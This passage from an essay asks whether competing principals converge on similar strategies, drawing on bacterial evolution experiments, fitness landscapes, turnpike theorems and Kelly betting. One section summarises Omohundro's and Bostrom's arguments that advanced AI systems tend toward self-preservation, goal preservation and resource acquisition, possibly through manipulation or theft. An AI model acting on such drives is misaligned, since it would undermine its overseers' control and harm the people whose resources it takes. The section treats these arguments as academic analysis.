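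The case suggests that principals may differ most in performance when one of them uses a resource that nobody else is using, even if competition has made them nearly equal at exploiting the familiar one. But a principal can pay for years of unprofitable research in the hope of a large return, and its rivals can copy what it finds. Large gains should therefore depend less on a lucky history in an economy than in a laboratory population.

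Blount and colleagues describe two other analytic replays. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually drove out a second that had been fitter earlier on. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from early clones of both and found that the eventual winners tended to win again, because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations. Similarly, the principal with the highest growth rate today may not be the one best placed to improve. Meyer and colleagues replayed the evolution of a virus that had evolved a new way to enter *E. coli* cells. It did so again only when the bacteria had acquired certain mutations of their own, so outcomes may also depend on a rival's history.

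### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995, Michael Travisano and his colleagues used Lenski's populations for the first experiment designed to measure the effect of history. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and started three new populations from each. These 36 populations evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar. At the start, the clones differed greatly in their fitness on maltose, although all had evolved in the same glucose medium. Evidently, mutations that made little difference to fitness on glucose made a large difference on maltose.

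The three copies of each clone make it possible to divide the outcome into three parts. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection* explains this division using a trait's average and its variance, which measures how widely the populations are spread around that average.

*Adaptation* is the change in the average across all populations. Chance pushes some populations up and others down, so it tends to widen the spread without moving the average much. *Chance* is the variance among populations from the same clone, which differ only in the mutations and losses they happened to undergo. *History* is the variance among the averages of the different clones, minus the variance that chance alone would produce in those averages. With three populations per clone, the amount subtracted is a third of the chance variance. Researchers also measure each population several times so they can subtract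 measurement error.

In an invented example, one clone starts on maltose with a fitness of 0.7 and another with 1.1. After a thousand generations, the first clone's three descendant populations have reached 1.19, 1.22 and 1.25, and the second's have reached 1.20, 1.23 and 1.26. The overall average has risen from 0.9 to 1.225, so adaptation is large. Populations from the same clone have a variance of 0.0009. The clone averages, 1.22 and 1.23, have a variance of only 0.00005, which is less than the 0.0003 expected from chance alone. The estimated effect of history is therefore zero, even though the clones began far apart.

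Travisano's actual populations behaved much like this. Those that started badly on maltose gained the most, and by the end the large initial differences in fitness had almost disappeared. For cell size, which had less influence on fitness in that environment, the effects of chance and history remained much larger relative to adaptation.

Fitness and cell size show this contrast because selection removes differences that affect reproduction but does not remove others. *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* gives a similar example in fruit flies. Laboratory populations founded from different wild ones at first differed strongly in how many eggs they laid early in life. This trait matters a great deal for fitness in the laboratory, and the populations converged in it after only 14 generations.

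Competition among the three principals would likewise tend to make them manage risk about equally well, but it would not tend to make their plans for the distant future more alike if those plans don't affect how they invest now.

### When history persists

Travisano's clones had been apart for only 2,000 generations and had lived in identical flasks. Blount and colleagues conclude from later historical difference experiments that convergence is weaker the longer populations have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed. For example, when Moore and Woods grew *E. coli* strains from different host animals in a glucose medium, the strains adapted at different rates, and their initial fitness did not fully explain the differences.

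*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* separated the effects of old genetic differences from those of recent ones. The researchers took four wild strains of *E. coli* and made three new versions of each by adding a single beneficial mutation. Three populations of each of the 16 types then evolved in each of four environments, 192 populations in all, for 2,000 generations. Final fitness depended on both the original strain and the added mutation, but only the added mutations had predictable effects.

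History affects genes more than it affects function. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* reconstructed ancient proteins and selected them for new functions. Chance made the genetic variation among lineages from the same starting protein about 30% greater than the variation within a single lineage. Different starting proteins increased the variation by a further 80%. These effects multiply, so the total was about 2.4 times the variation within a lineage, even though selection for the new function was strong throughout.

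Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show what determines whether the effects of history persist. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two distantly related yeasts that share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. They started 15 populations of fission yeast and kept ten going for 10,000 generations, under the same conditions an earlier team had used to evolve budding yeast (baker's yeast). All ten became fitter, often in similar ways. Most commonly, they changed how they process sugar, which reduced their need for the oxygen that was scarce in the unshaken, covered plates. Wild fission yeasts have evolved similar changes, but the budding yeast in the earlier experiment had not.

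The two species did not converge even in fitness. The budding yeast started much fitter and also gained more, whereas on maltose those that started least fit improved most. N'Guessan and colleagues suggest that budding yeast was better prepared because its ancestors had often lived without oxygen, while fission yeast ferments poorly without it. They also caution that the same plate may not impose the same pressures on both species. Lack of oxygen is a more serious problem for a poor fermenter, so part of the apparent effect of history may be due to this difference in pressures.

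In fruit flies, by contrast, selection almost completely erased differences in development time and mortality between populations. Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fixation*, worked with populations that had bred for hundreds of generations on either a 10-day or a 28-day cycle. Flies on the short cycle develop faster and die younger. The researchers moved ten populations from each cycle to the other. After about 143 generations on the short cycle, or about 51 on the long one, the moved flies no longer differed significantly in mortality from flies that had always lived on that cycle. Their development times converged too.

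The flies' genes also converged, which is more surprising. Arnold and colleagues compared the frequencies of gene variants at 1,389,963 positions in the genome and found none at which the moved populations differed significantly from the established ones. The test counted only differences that were both statistically reliable and fairly large, so smaller ones may remain. The populations probably matched so closely because they had kept their old genetic variants. At some positions where a variant seemed to have disappeared, deeper sequencing found it at very low frequency. All the populations came from one ancestral stock, and they reproduce sexually, which lets them recombine existing variants. Unlike Lenski's bacteria, they did not have to wait for new mutations when conditions changed.

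*Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) examines how a population evolves after it loses one way of adapting. *E. coli* can grow hair-like fibres that let cells stick together in a film at the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Growing them takes energy. The researchers deleted *fimA*, a gene the bacteria need to make these fibres, and let bacteria with and without it evolve for 91 days, or 215 generations. Six populations of each type lived in well-shaken flasks, where oxygen is much the same everywhere, and six in tubes, where it varies with depth.

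At first the bacteria without the gene had the advantage in both vessels, since they used no resources on fibres that did them little good. In the flasks, both kinds adapted well. In the tubes, the normal bacteria soon evolved stronger films, spread to the surface and eventually overtook the ancestor that lacked the gene. The populations without *fimA* there reached an average fitness of only 1.04 relative to their own ancestor, which could not be distinguished from no gain, while the other three groups averaged between 1.29 and 1.40. *E. coli* has other sets of genes for such fibres, most of them normally inactive, but none of the populations without *fimA* regained the ability to form a film.

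An early saving closed off a larger gain, but only in the environment with more than one place to live. A principal that shuts its research laboratory to cut costs could likewise grow faster for some years and then be unable to enter a new industry. But it could buy another laboratory, so its position would be more like that of the flies that recovered an old variant than that of bacteria with a deleted gene. Patton and colleagues also did not establish that their bacteria were permanently stuck. Their experiment lasted 215 generations, while Lenski's bacteria needed about 31,000 to begin using citrate.

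## One peak or many: why the starting point can decide the end point

The bacteria that evolved the ability to use citrate could do so only because of earlier mutations that had spread for other reasons. Biologists picture this dependence with a *fitness landscape*, a map in which each genotype's height represents its success. Selection moves a population uphill. Sewall Wright, who introduced the picture in 1932, worried that the landscape might have many peaks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes his warning that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" while innumerable higher peaks exist elsewhere. The same picture works for strategies if height represents a principal's growth rate, at least while rivals' behaviour stays fixed.

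### How interactions create peaks

Suppose a furniture firm can employ craftsmen (0) or use machines (1), and can take custom orders (0) or sell standard goods (1). Its yearly growth, in per cent, depends on both choices:

| | Custom orders (0) | Standard goods (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Craftsmen (0) | 5 | 3 |
| Machines (1) | 4 | 7 |

A firm at 00, with craftsmen and custom orders, grows at 5%. Buying machines alone lowers growth to 4%, and changing the product alone lowers it to 3%. A firm that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore stay at 00, a *local peak*, although making both changes (11) would give 7%. A firm that starts at 01 or 10 will reach 11 if it makes whichever single change helps most. If it instead takes the first improvement it finds, whether it ends up at 11 or 00 depends on luck, because either change raises growth.

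There are two peaks because the choices interact. Machines lower growth by one point in a firm that takes custom orders but raise it by four points in a firm that sells standard goods. If machines had the same effect whatever a firm sold, the firm could make each choice separately, and every firm would reach the same peak.

### The NK model and Levinthal's firms

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the *NK model* to study how the number of interactions affects the number of peaks. As Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, explains, a design has N parts, each in one of two states, which gives 2^N possible designs. Each part contributes to fitness, and its contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The fitness of the whole is the average contribution:

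F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

The computer draws each part's contribution at random between 0 and 1, with a separate draw for every combination of the K + 1 states that affect it. Changing one part therefore switches its own contribution, and that of every part that depends on it, to a different random draw.

With K = 0 there is one peak, and every climb ends there. With K = N − 1, changing one part randomly changes every part's contribution to fitness, so neighbouring designs are no more alike in fitness than distant ones. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, calculate the expected number of local peaks in this second case. A design is a local peak if it is fitter than all N designs that differ from it in one part. The design and its N neighbours all have random fitness values, so the chance that the design is the fittest of them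 is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local peaks among the 2^N possible designs is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for N = 10 and about 50,000 for N = 20.

Climbs on such a landscape are short because each step up roughly halves the number of better neighbours, so a climber can reach only a tiny fraction of the peaks. Kauffman and Levin calculate that, for chains of 64 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), a climber starting from the worst chain could reach at most about 10¹⁵ of some 10⁸⁰ peaks. But when K is small, the highest peaks share many settings, so competitors that stop on different peaks may still look alike.

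Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, applied the idea to firms. In his simulations, firms improve by local changes while selection acts on the population of firms. If the landscape has several peaks, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect, because it influences which peak the firm finds.

This weakens an argument associated with the economist Milton Friedman, that competition makes firms behave as if they had chosen the best strategy. In *Mendelian explorations*, Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) read Levinthal's work as refuting that argument for complex environments, since adaptation and selection lead firms to the nearest peak, which may be far from the best one. But the random interactions in the simulation are an assumption, so its results don't show how rugged the landscape of real business strategies is. We can't test that by founding a quarter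 of a million firms that differ in one decision at a time, though biologists can do something close to this with genes.

### What measured landscapes look like

In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Joseph Thornton, Bryan Dickinson and their colleagues tested how the effect of the starting point grows with evolutionary distance. They used six proteins, some modern and some reconstructed from the distant past, from a family whose members attach to one or both of two partners, BID and NOXA. Three of the six attached to both partners, and the researchers selected these to stop attaching to NOXA. The other three attached only to BID, and the researchers selected these to attach to NOXA as well. Each protein evolved in four separate populations for four days.

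All 24 populations acquired the required function, but through very different changes. Of 100 amino-acid changes that became reasonably common, 73 appeared in only one population. On average, populations that started from the same protein differed in 78% of their changes, while those that started from different proteins differed in 92%.

The effect of chance was about the same whether the starting proteins were close or distant relatives, but the effect of history grew as they became more distantly related. For starting proteins that had been separate since before the common ancestor of all animals, the effect of history was about three times that of chance. When the researchers moved successful changes from one starting protein into another, eleven of twelve transfers failed, and the exception was between the two most similar proteins. Changes that work in one setting often fail in another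 for the same reason that machines hurt the furniture firm with custom orders, and principals who copy only part of a rival's complex strategy can have the same problem.

A further test compared the human protein MCL-1 with two evolved proteins that had come to attach to the same partners through different changes. When the researchers selected for a new function, attaching to NOXA alone, MCL-1 evolved it readily and the other two died out.

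A much larger experiment gives a more hopeful picture of local peaks. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) varied nine positions in the *E. coli* gene for the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim targets. Four letters at nine positions give 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, and the team measured the fitness of 99.7% of them in the presence of the drug. They found 514 peaks, about as many as a random landscape would have. Of these, 408 had lower fitness than the ordinary form of the gene, and only 74 counted as high.

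Only 14% of the peaks were high, but 76.5% of a million simulated climbs from random starting points ended on one. The high peaks have far wider slopes. A typical low peak was accessible from 28 variants, and a typical high peak from 69% of the landscape. *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (Quanta Magazine, 2023) describes the high peaks as more like Mount Fuji than the Matterhorn. The number of peaks is therefore a poor guide to how often climbers end up on a low one.

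The starting point still mattered to a limited extent. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 climbs from each of 1,000 variants. From 21% of the variants, no climb reached a high peak. That is close to the overall failure rate, so most failures seem to come from bad starting points rather than bad luck along the way. From the other 79%, climbs reached many different high peaks, and only about a third reached even the most common one. So from most starting points, climbs converged on similar performance, but which genotype they reached depended on chance.

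These results come from a small part of one gene. Papkou and colleagues say its high peaks may have been easy to reach because they all have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a critical position, and a single mutation can convert one into the other. Later studies of DNA sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off also found rugged landscapes. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* counts 2,092 peaks, of which 58 work better than the natural site. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* finds between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks for each of three other proteins, with 61 to 199 better than the natural site.

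Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, conclude from this body of work that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable without trapping it. They caution that laboratory maps measure success under simplified conditions, so a route open in the laboratory may not be available in nature.

### Ways off a local peak

Whether a design is a peak depends on the moves a searcher can make. The furniture firm at 00 can escape in one step if it can change its equipment and its product together. In Kauffman and Levin's random landscape with N = 10, allowing two changes at a time cuts the expected number of peaks from 93 to 18, because a design must beat 55 alternatives instead of 10 to count as a peak.

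Very long jumps land on designs unrelated to the present one, so they lose whatever made it good. On average, each successful jump lands halfway between the current rank and the top, which halves the share of designs that are better and doubles the wait for the next success. By Kauffman and Levin's formula, a searcher finds about 11 improvements in the first thousand rounds and needs about a million rounds to find ten more. Kauffman and Levin recommend searching widely at first and locally later.

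A changed environment can also move a competitor off a lower peak. If demand for custom furniture collapses and growth at 00 drops from 5% to 2%, either single change becomes an improvement, and making the other then takes the firm to 11. When demand recovers, the firm stays at 11, because growth there is 7%, compared with 5% at 00. But the shock may also put the firm out of business before it adapts. In Levinthal's simulations, firms whose parts interacted strongly failed at high rates when the environment changed, and their survival depended heavily on successful reorientation.

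Sexual organisms can combine parts that evolved separately. A parent at 10 and another at 01 can have offspring at 11, though equally at 00. In simulations that Altenberg describes, recombination made little difference on highly rugged landscapes and could help or hurt on smoother ones. Dividing the population into partly separate groups helped more on more rugged landscapes, as Wright had proposed, since small groups can drift off a peak by chance. In a related experiment with a fluorescent protein, described by Li and colleagues, some bacterial populations first accumulated mutations that had no immediate effect. These populations later evolved a new colour faster, reached higher peaks and ended up more different from one another than populations without such mutations. A principal that keeps several small side businesses may benefit in the same way when conditions change.

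The remaining way is to accept a temporary loss. Marengo and colleagues simulated searchers on landscapes with 12 parts. Searchers that sometimes accepted a slightly worse position did worse than strict climbers on simple landscapes, where climbing already leads to the top. On complex landscapes, the strict climbers soon got stuck, while the searchers that accepted losses kept slowly improving.

Accepting losses at random is wasteful if one can see where the higher peak is. A furniture firm that knows the table can buy machines in the first year, grow at 4%, and switch to standard goods in the second. It gives up one percentage point of growth for a year and recovers it after about six months at 7%. Incomplete knowledge can also help. In the simulations in *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000), managers searched with a mental picture that left out most of the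 landscape's dimensions, yet it was a powerful guide early on.

### Planners with powerful AI

AI could make competitors much better at judging which peaks are highest. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The rankings by the human evaluators, 346 managers and three trained investors, had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the outcome. The best model reached 0.74, putting about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human. Thirty projects is a small sample, and the models only had to compare existing ventures, not think of new ones. Still, choosing among known peaks is a large part of strategy, and AI is evidently good at it.

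Knowing how the parts interact does not always reveal the best design. Altenberg reports proofs that finding the highest peak is NP-complete when each part depends on two or more others chosen at random, even for someone who has all the tables of contributions. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. The difficulty matters less in competition, because a principal only has to match its rivals, and they face it too.

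The number of experiments one can run is a more serious limit. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 candidates. On a landscape generated with the NK model, the best candidate was worth 8.76 and the starting one 6.87. The language models' final choices averaged between 7.62 and 7.76. A simple scripted rule, which mostly tried neighbours of its best candidate so far, averaged 7.87. Three of the language models used at least three-quarters of their measurements to retest candidates.

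That failure may be temporary. The models had no tools, the researchers had tuned the scripted rule to each landscape, and an AI system that can write code could run such a rule itself. However, other studies find similar behavior. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports that language models search greedily and close to their current best, which works when good solutions are plentiful but fails when they are isolated. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that evolutionary search guided by language models explores more narrowly than classical evolutionary search. Better search methods can correct this, and *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) suggests random restarts and occasional long jumps.

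Better methods can't supply missing information, though. Karim and Keon's generated landscape has four positions, and the contribution of each depends on a pair of letters from an alphabet of 20. That makes up to 1,600 independent random numbers, and no searcher, however intelligent, could learn them all from 60 readings. Even a rule given advance information about which candidates worked at all reached only 8.00. Real markets are less random, so a planner can use one part of the landscape to learn about another and replace some experiments with simulation. Foresight helps most when such regularities exist. Without them, two equally intelligent planners who start in different places will know about different parts of the landscape.

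Some discoveries are also hard to foresee because they depend on others that nobody has made yet. Marengo and colleagues give the example of IBM, which launched its personal computer with a tiny subset of its eventual uses in mind. Most of the other uses came from later inventions that the computer made possible. A planner in 1981 could not have compared strategies built on those uses, however carefully it reasoned.

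Commitments can also keep a principal from reaching the higher peak. It may have signed thirty-year leases, or its values may rule out every profitable route there. A principal that does try to move may not survive, because a firm partway through a costly change looks much like a badly run one. In *Myopia of Selection*, Levinthal and Posen found in NK simulations that selection among firms can produce systematic errors, which depend on how the firms search.

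A one-off switching cost alone should not keep a patient principal on a lower peak forever. Suppose switching strategies destroys a fifth of its wealth but raises its growth by one percentage point a year. It catches up with where it would have been after ln(1/0.8)/0.01, or about 22 years. If the gain is only a tenth of a point, it still catches up after about 223 years. A principal that wants the highest long-run growth and knows of the better peak will therefore switch whenever it is allowed to and can survive the switch.

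Powerful AI should therefore reduce differences in performance more than differences in strategy. It helps principals leave low peaks, and the gain from doing so grows with time, but they gain nothing by moving between peaks of equal height. If forests and patents yield the same long-run growth, the museum founder can keep its forests and the accumulator can keep its patents indefinitely, even if both follow excellent advice.

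## Why different aims can recommend the same growth strategy

Principals have no reason to switch between strategies that produce equal growth, but principals with different aims may still share a reason to seek growth. Museums and poverty relief both cost money, and a principal with ten times the wealth can pay for roughly ten times as much of either. The museum founder, the poverty reliever and the accumulator might therefore all do best by growing their wealth as fast as they can for a long time before spending it on different things.

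### Resources as a means to almost any aim

The best-known form of this argument is about AI systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would play better with more computing power, which costs money, so it has a reason to acquire money. On the website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro applies the same reasoning to anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees and companies.

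Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom (2012) called this *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will*. Acquiring resources is a clear example, because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Even an agent that only wanted 32 paperclips could use more resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for them.

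Instrumental convergence concerns agents' strategies. Bostrom expects their final goals to stay different, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Someone who plans to save for fifty years to found museums therefore has a reason to specify that purpose in a deed of trust, in case their successors come to care only about the size of the fund. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts keeping promises as a final goal so that others will trade with it.

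The argument applies only when the aim is far enough in the future that waiting does little harm. A founder who wants to save one building from demolition next year can't wait. Whether the poverty reliever should wait depends on how fast the cost of helping a family rises. A dollar invested at 5% a year becomes about $11.50 in fifty years, but if the cost of lifting a family out of poverty rises by 6% a year, that cost grows more than 18-fold over the same period. The poverty reliever would then help more families by giving now.

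The principal must also be able to convert resources into what it wants. If three museum founders all want Vermeers and each triples their wealth, they will mostly drive up the price, because fewer than forty of his paintings survive. Principals that each want to own more than their rivals have a similar problem, because they cannot all succeed.

Finally, the principal must not care how it gets its resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that systems will be motivated to take what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The poverty reliever that refuses to lend to poor households at high interest gives up whatever growth those loans would bring, even though the money would serve its aim.

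Bostrom mentions several of these limits, including impatience, values that forbid some technologies, and rivals who have already taken what is available. The paper's most convincing examples involve a superintelligence that has no rivals and can expand while giving up almost nothing. Competing principals usually have to give something up to get more, and how much they will give up depends on their aims.

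The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis, using decision theory to conclude that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we should not give better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. This objection does not apply to the three principals, because their aims are far from random. Money buys land, buildings, food and medicine, so it helps with all three aims.

### The turnpike theorem of production

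As Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, remark, the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom are primarily philosophical. Economists have proved a narrower claim exactly. It concerns a model that John von Neumann published in 1937, which describes an economy as a list of activities. Each activity turns certain amounts of goods at the start of a year into other amounts at the end. If A is the table of inputs, B the table of outputs and x the list of levels at which the activities run, the economy can multiply every stock by the factor α in a year whenever

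Bx ≥ αAx

Von Neumann showed that there is a largest factor by which an economy can multiply all its stocks in each period. To grow that fast, the economy must hold its goods in the right proportions. All its stocks then grow at the same rate, along the path of fastest balanced growth.

Suppose a planner wants as much as possible of a particular mix of goods at the end of year T. In 1958 Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that, if T is large, the best plan spends nearly all its time close to the path of fastest balanced growth, whatever final mix the planner wants. They compared this path to a turnpike, or toll motorway. A driver on a long journey goes out of the way to join it and leaves it near the destination. Their proof covered only two sectors and had a gap, but Roy Radner and Lionel McKenzie soon supplied general proofs. Radner showed that, for any chosen distance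 from the turnpike, there is an upper limit on the number of years the best plan spends farther away than that, and this limit does not depend on T.

Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, recount how McKenzie later sorted such results by when the plans come together. Plans with the same starting stocks but different final stocks stay close in the early years, as with the three principals. Plans that differ in both starting and final stocks come together in the middle years. Over an endless horizon, plans with different starting stocks eventually come together and stay together, so the starting point stops mattering, as it does for the marble in the bowl.

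Khan and Piazza's own theorems are about forests. Even if a manager must hand a forest on exactly as it was received, the best plan over a long enough tenure keeps the forest for most of that time close to the mix of tree ages with the highest sustainable timber yield, then restores the original mix before the end.

### A worked example

Imagine an economy with two goods, steel and grain. An owner who puts s units of steel and g units of grain into production gets, a year later,

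total output = 2.2 × √(s × g)

and can divide that total between steel and grain in any way. An owner with 50 of each produces 110, which is growth of 10%. An owner with 80 and 20 produces only 88. The equal mix is therefore the turnpike.

The museum founder and the poverty reliever both start with 80 units of steel and 20 of grain. In year 20, the founder wants as much steel as possible for its buildings, and the poverty reliever wants as much grain as possible. Both produce 88 units in the first year. Both should then divide their output equally between steel and grain every year until the last, when the founder makes only steel and the poverty reliever only grain. Each ends with 88 × 1.1¹⁹, or about 538, units of the good it wants. If the founder had started each year from the second on with 60% steel and 40% grain, its stock would have grown by only 7.8% a year and it would have ended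 with about 365 units of steel.

The example also shows why the best plan spends only a limited number of years off the turnpike. No plan can multiply total stocks by more than 1.1 in a year. In a lopsided year, meaning one that begins with a mix of 60:40 or more uneven, stocks are multiplied by less than 98% of that. So a plan with τ lopsided years ends with at most 0.98^τ × 100 × 1.1^T units. The plan above ends with 80% of 100 × 1.1^T, and the best plan must do at least as well. Because 0.98¹² is less than 0.8, the best plan can have at most eleven lopsided years, whether T is 20 or 2,000. It has only one, the first.

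Real owners can't turn a steelworks into a farm overnight, so they would need longer to join the turnpike and to leave it. The theorem also rests on strong assumptions:

- Doubling all inputs doubles all outputs, so a fortune never outgrows its opportunities.
- Owners can combine activities freely without spoiling them. This rules out separate peaks like those of the furniture firm.
- Every good can be produced. Land and other fixed resources are never scarce.
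- One mix of goods grows fastest. If several mixes tie, the best plans only have to stay near one or another of them.
- The owner faces no risk, spends nothing before the end, and uses technology that never changes.

Mathematicians have relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) lets production possibilities change over time and shows that part of the theory survives. Under suitable conditions, for example, the sets of prices that go with different efficient plans still converge. But risk and early spending matter most for the three principals, because different values lead to different choices about both.

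### Long horizons and attitudes to risk

A principal's attitude to risk depends on how much an extra dollar helps its aim. Let U(W) be how well wealth W serves the aim. Economists define *relative risk aversion* as

R(W) = −W × U″(W) / U′(W)

where U′ is the value of one extra dollar and U″ is the rate at which that value changes as wealth grows. If R is 2, a principal that becomes 1% richer values the next dollar about 2% less. If R is 0, the millionth dollar is worth as much as the first, and the principal cares only about average winnings. Logarithmic utility, which underlies the Kelly rule, has R equal to 1 at every level of wealth.

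For most aims, R changes with wealth, and two principals can differ greatly while they are poor. The *portfolio turnpike theorem* gives the conditions under which that difference stops mattering. Jan Mossin proved a special case in 1968, and Nils Hakansson and others extended it in the 1970s. Huberman and Ross (1983) then showed in *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* that, with some qualifications, an investor's best portfolio converges as the horizon lengthens if and only if the investor's R converges as wealth rises. Two investors whose R approaches the same number will therefore choose nearly the same portfolio when the horizon is long.

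Suppose the museum founder has $20 million and must have at least $10 million left at the end to house its first collection. Above that minimum, it values money logarithmically. Its R is 2 now, would be 1.1 if it owned $110 million, and approaches 1 as it gets richer. The founder's best plan is to put enough in safe bonds to guarantee the $10 million and invest the rest as a purely logarithmic investor would. If bonds pay 2%, it must set aside $8.2 million for a horizon of 10 years, $1.4 million for 100 years and $0.2 million for 200 years. With a 200-year horizon, the founder's initial portfolio is therefore almost identical to that of an investor with no minimum.

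In this example, the difference between the two portfolios halves with every 35 years added to the horizon. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) derives the speed of convergence for a wide class of markets. This speed depends on the interest rate and on how quickly the investors' preferences become alike at high wealth. If bonds paid nothing, the founder would have to set aside the full $10 million at any horizon. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that safe investments keep growing, as *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes* (Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues, 2011) explains. *Portfolio turnpikes* (Dybvig, Rogers and Back, 1999) proves one of the more general versions of the theorem, but argues that convergence often takes too long to be relevant. This objection is serious for a pension saver but weaker for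 a state or a family trust that plans over centuries.

Many principals are groups whose members disagree about risk. Guasoni and colleagues considered the manager of a retirement fund who maximizes a weighted sum of the members' welfare. Over a long horizon, the manager ends up investing as the least risk-averse member would, because further gains lose their value most slowly for that member. Yamamichi calculates how fast this happens, and the formulas can be applied to a family whose members have R of 1, 2 and 5, with bonds at 2%. They imply that the gap between the fund's portfolio and the least risk-averse member's halves with about every 69 years added to the horizon if the manager divides the final wealth to maximize the weighted sum, or about every 35 years if each member gets a fixed percentage. A family or a state could therefore come to invest like a bold individual without any of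 its members becoming bolder.

### Differences that a long horizon does not remove

If two investors' R approaches different numbers, their portfolios stay apart at every horizon. Robert C. Merton worked out by how much for an investor with constant R who can hold one safe and one risky asset, and Merton (1971) extended the analysis to more general preferences and price movements. In the simplest case,

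risky share = excess return / (R × variance)

The excess return is the risky asset's average return above the safe rate. The variance is the square of the asset's volatility, which is the typical size of its yearly fluctuations. The formula does not include the investor's horizon.

Fluctuations reduce compound growth, since a fortune that gains 20% and then loses 20% ends at 96% of where it began. The long-run growth rate above the safe rate is therefore

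growth = risky share × excess return − ½ × (risky share)² × variance

With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the variance is 0.04, and the two formulas give these results:

| Relative risk aversion | Risky share | Yearly growth above the safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250% | 0% |
| 1 | 125% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.1% |

An investor with a share of 125% borrows an amount equal to a quarter of its wealth to buy more of the risky asset. Wealth grows fastest when R is 1. An investor with an R of 0.5 borrows so much that fluctuations reduce its growth to that of a safe deposit. The growth-maximizing strategy therefore suits only one attitude to risk.

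Over a long enough horizon, someone who follows the logarithmic strategy almost certainly ends up richer than anyone who follows a substantially different one. Some people have concluded that the strategy is therefore right for everyone with such a horizon. Samuelson objected in a 1971 article, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. His example was an investment that turns each dollar into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability. It returns $1.50 on average, but one win and one loss together turn a dollar into $0.81, so someone who reinvests everything typically loses 10% a round. Under the Kelly rule, an investor stakes 42% of their wealth each time and typically gains 10% a round.

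After ten rounds, the typical Kelly gambler has about $2.60 for each starting dollar, and the typical gambler who stakes everything has 35 cents. But the average is $6.70 for Kelly gamblers and $57.70 for those who stake everything, because one in 1,024 of the latter wins every round and ends with more than $20,000. Someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything, and more rounds strengthen the case. Someone with R of 5 should stake less than the Kelly gambler, however many rounds remain. In a later article, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted as Samuelson (2011), Samuelson granted that the Kelly gambler would beat him with odds approaching certainty, but he preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

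Samuelson's logic was right, but the Kelly rule suits more aims than his objection might suggest. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, points out that the rule also maximizes median wealth and minimizes the time needed to reach a large target. A principal that wants a billion dollars as soon as possible, or the best typical result, should therefore follow the rule even if its utility is not logarithmic. Ziemba also warns that the rule can require extremely large bets on favourable opportunities.

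*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* criticizes Samuelson's framework for letting people justify reckless behaviour by choosing a convenient utility function, and instead interprets the logarithm as the growth rate that a single investor experiences over time. But a philanthropist who thinks the thousandth vaccination does as much good as the first has a real reason to care about averages, so this criticism does not refute Samuelson's main point. In the experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, subjects acted roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, but almost as if they valued every unit equally when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. Part of what looks like a personal taste for risk may therefore be a response to circumstances, and principals in the same market share those circumstances.

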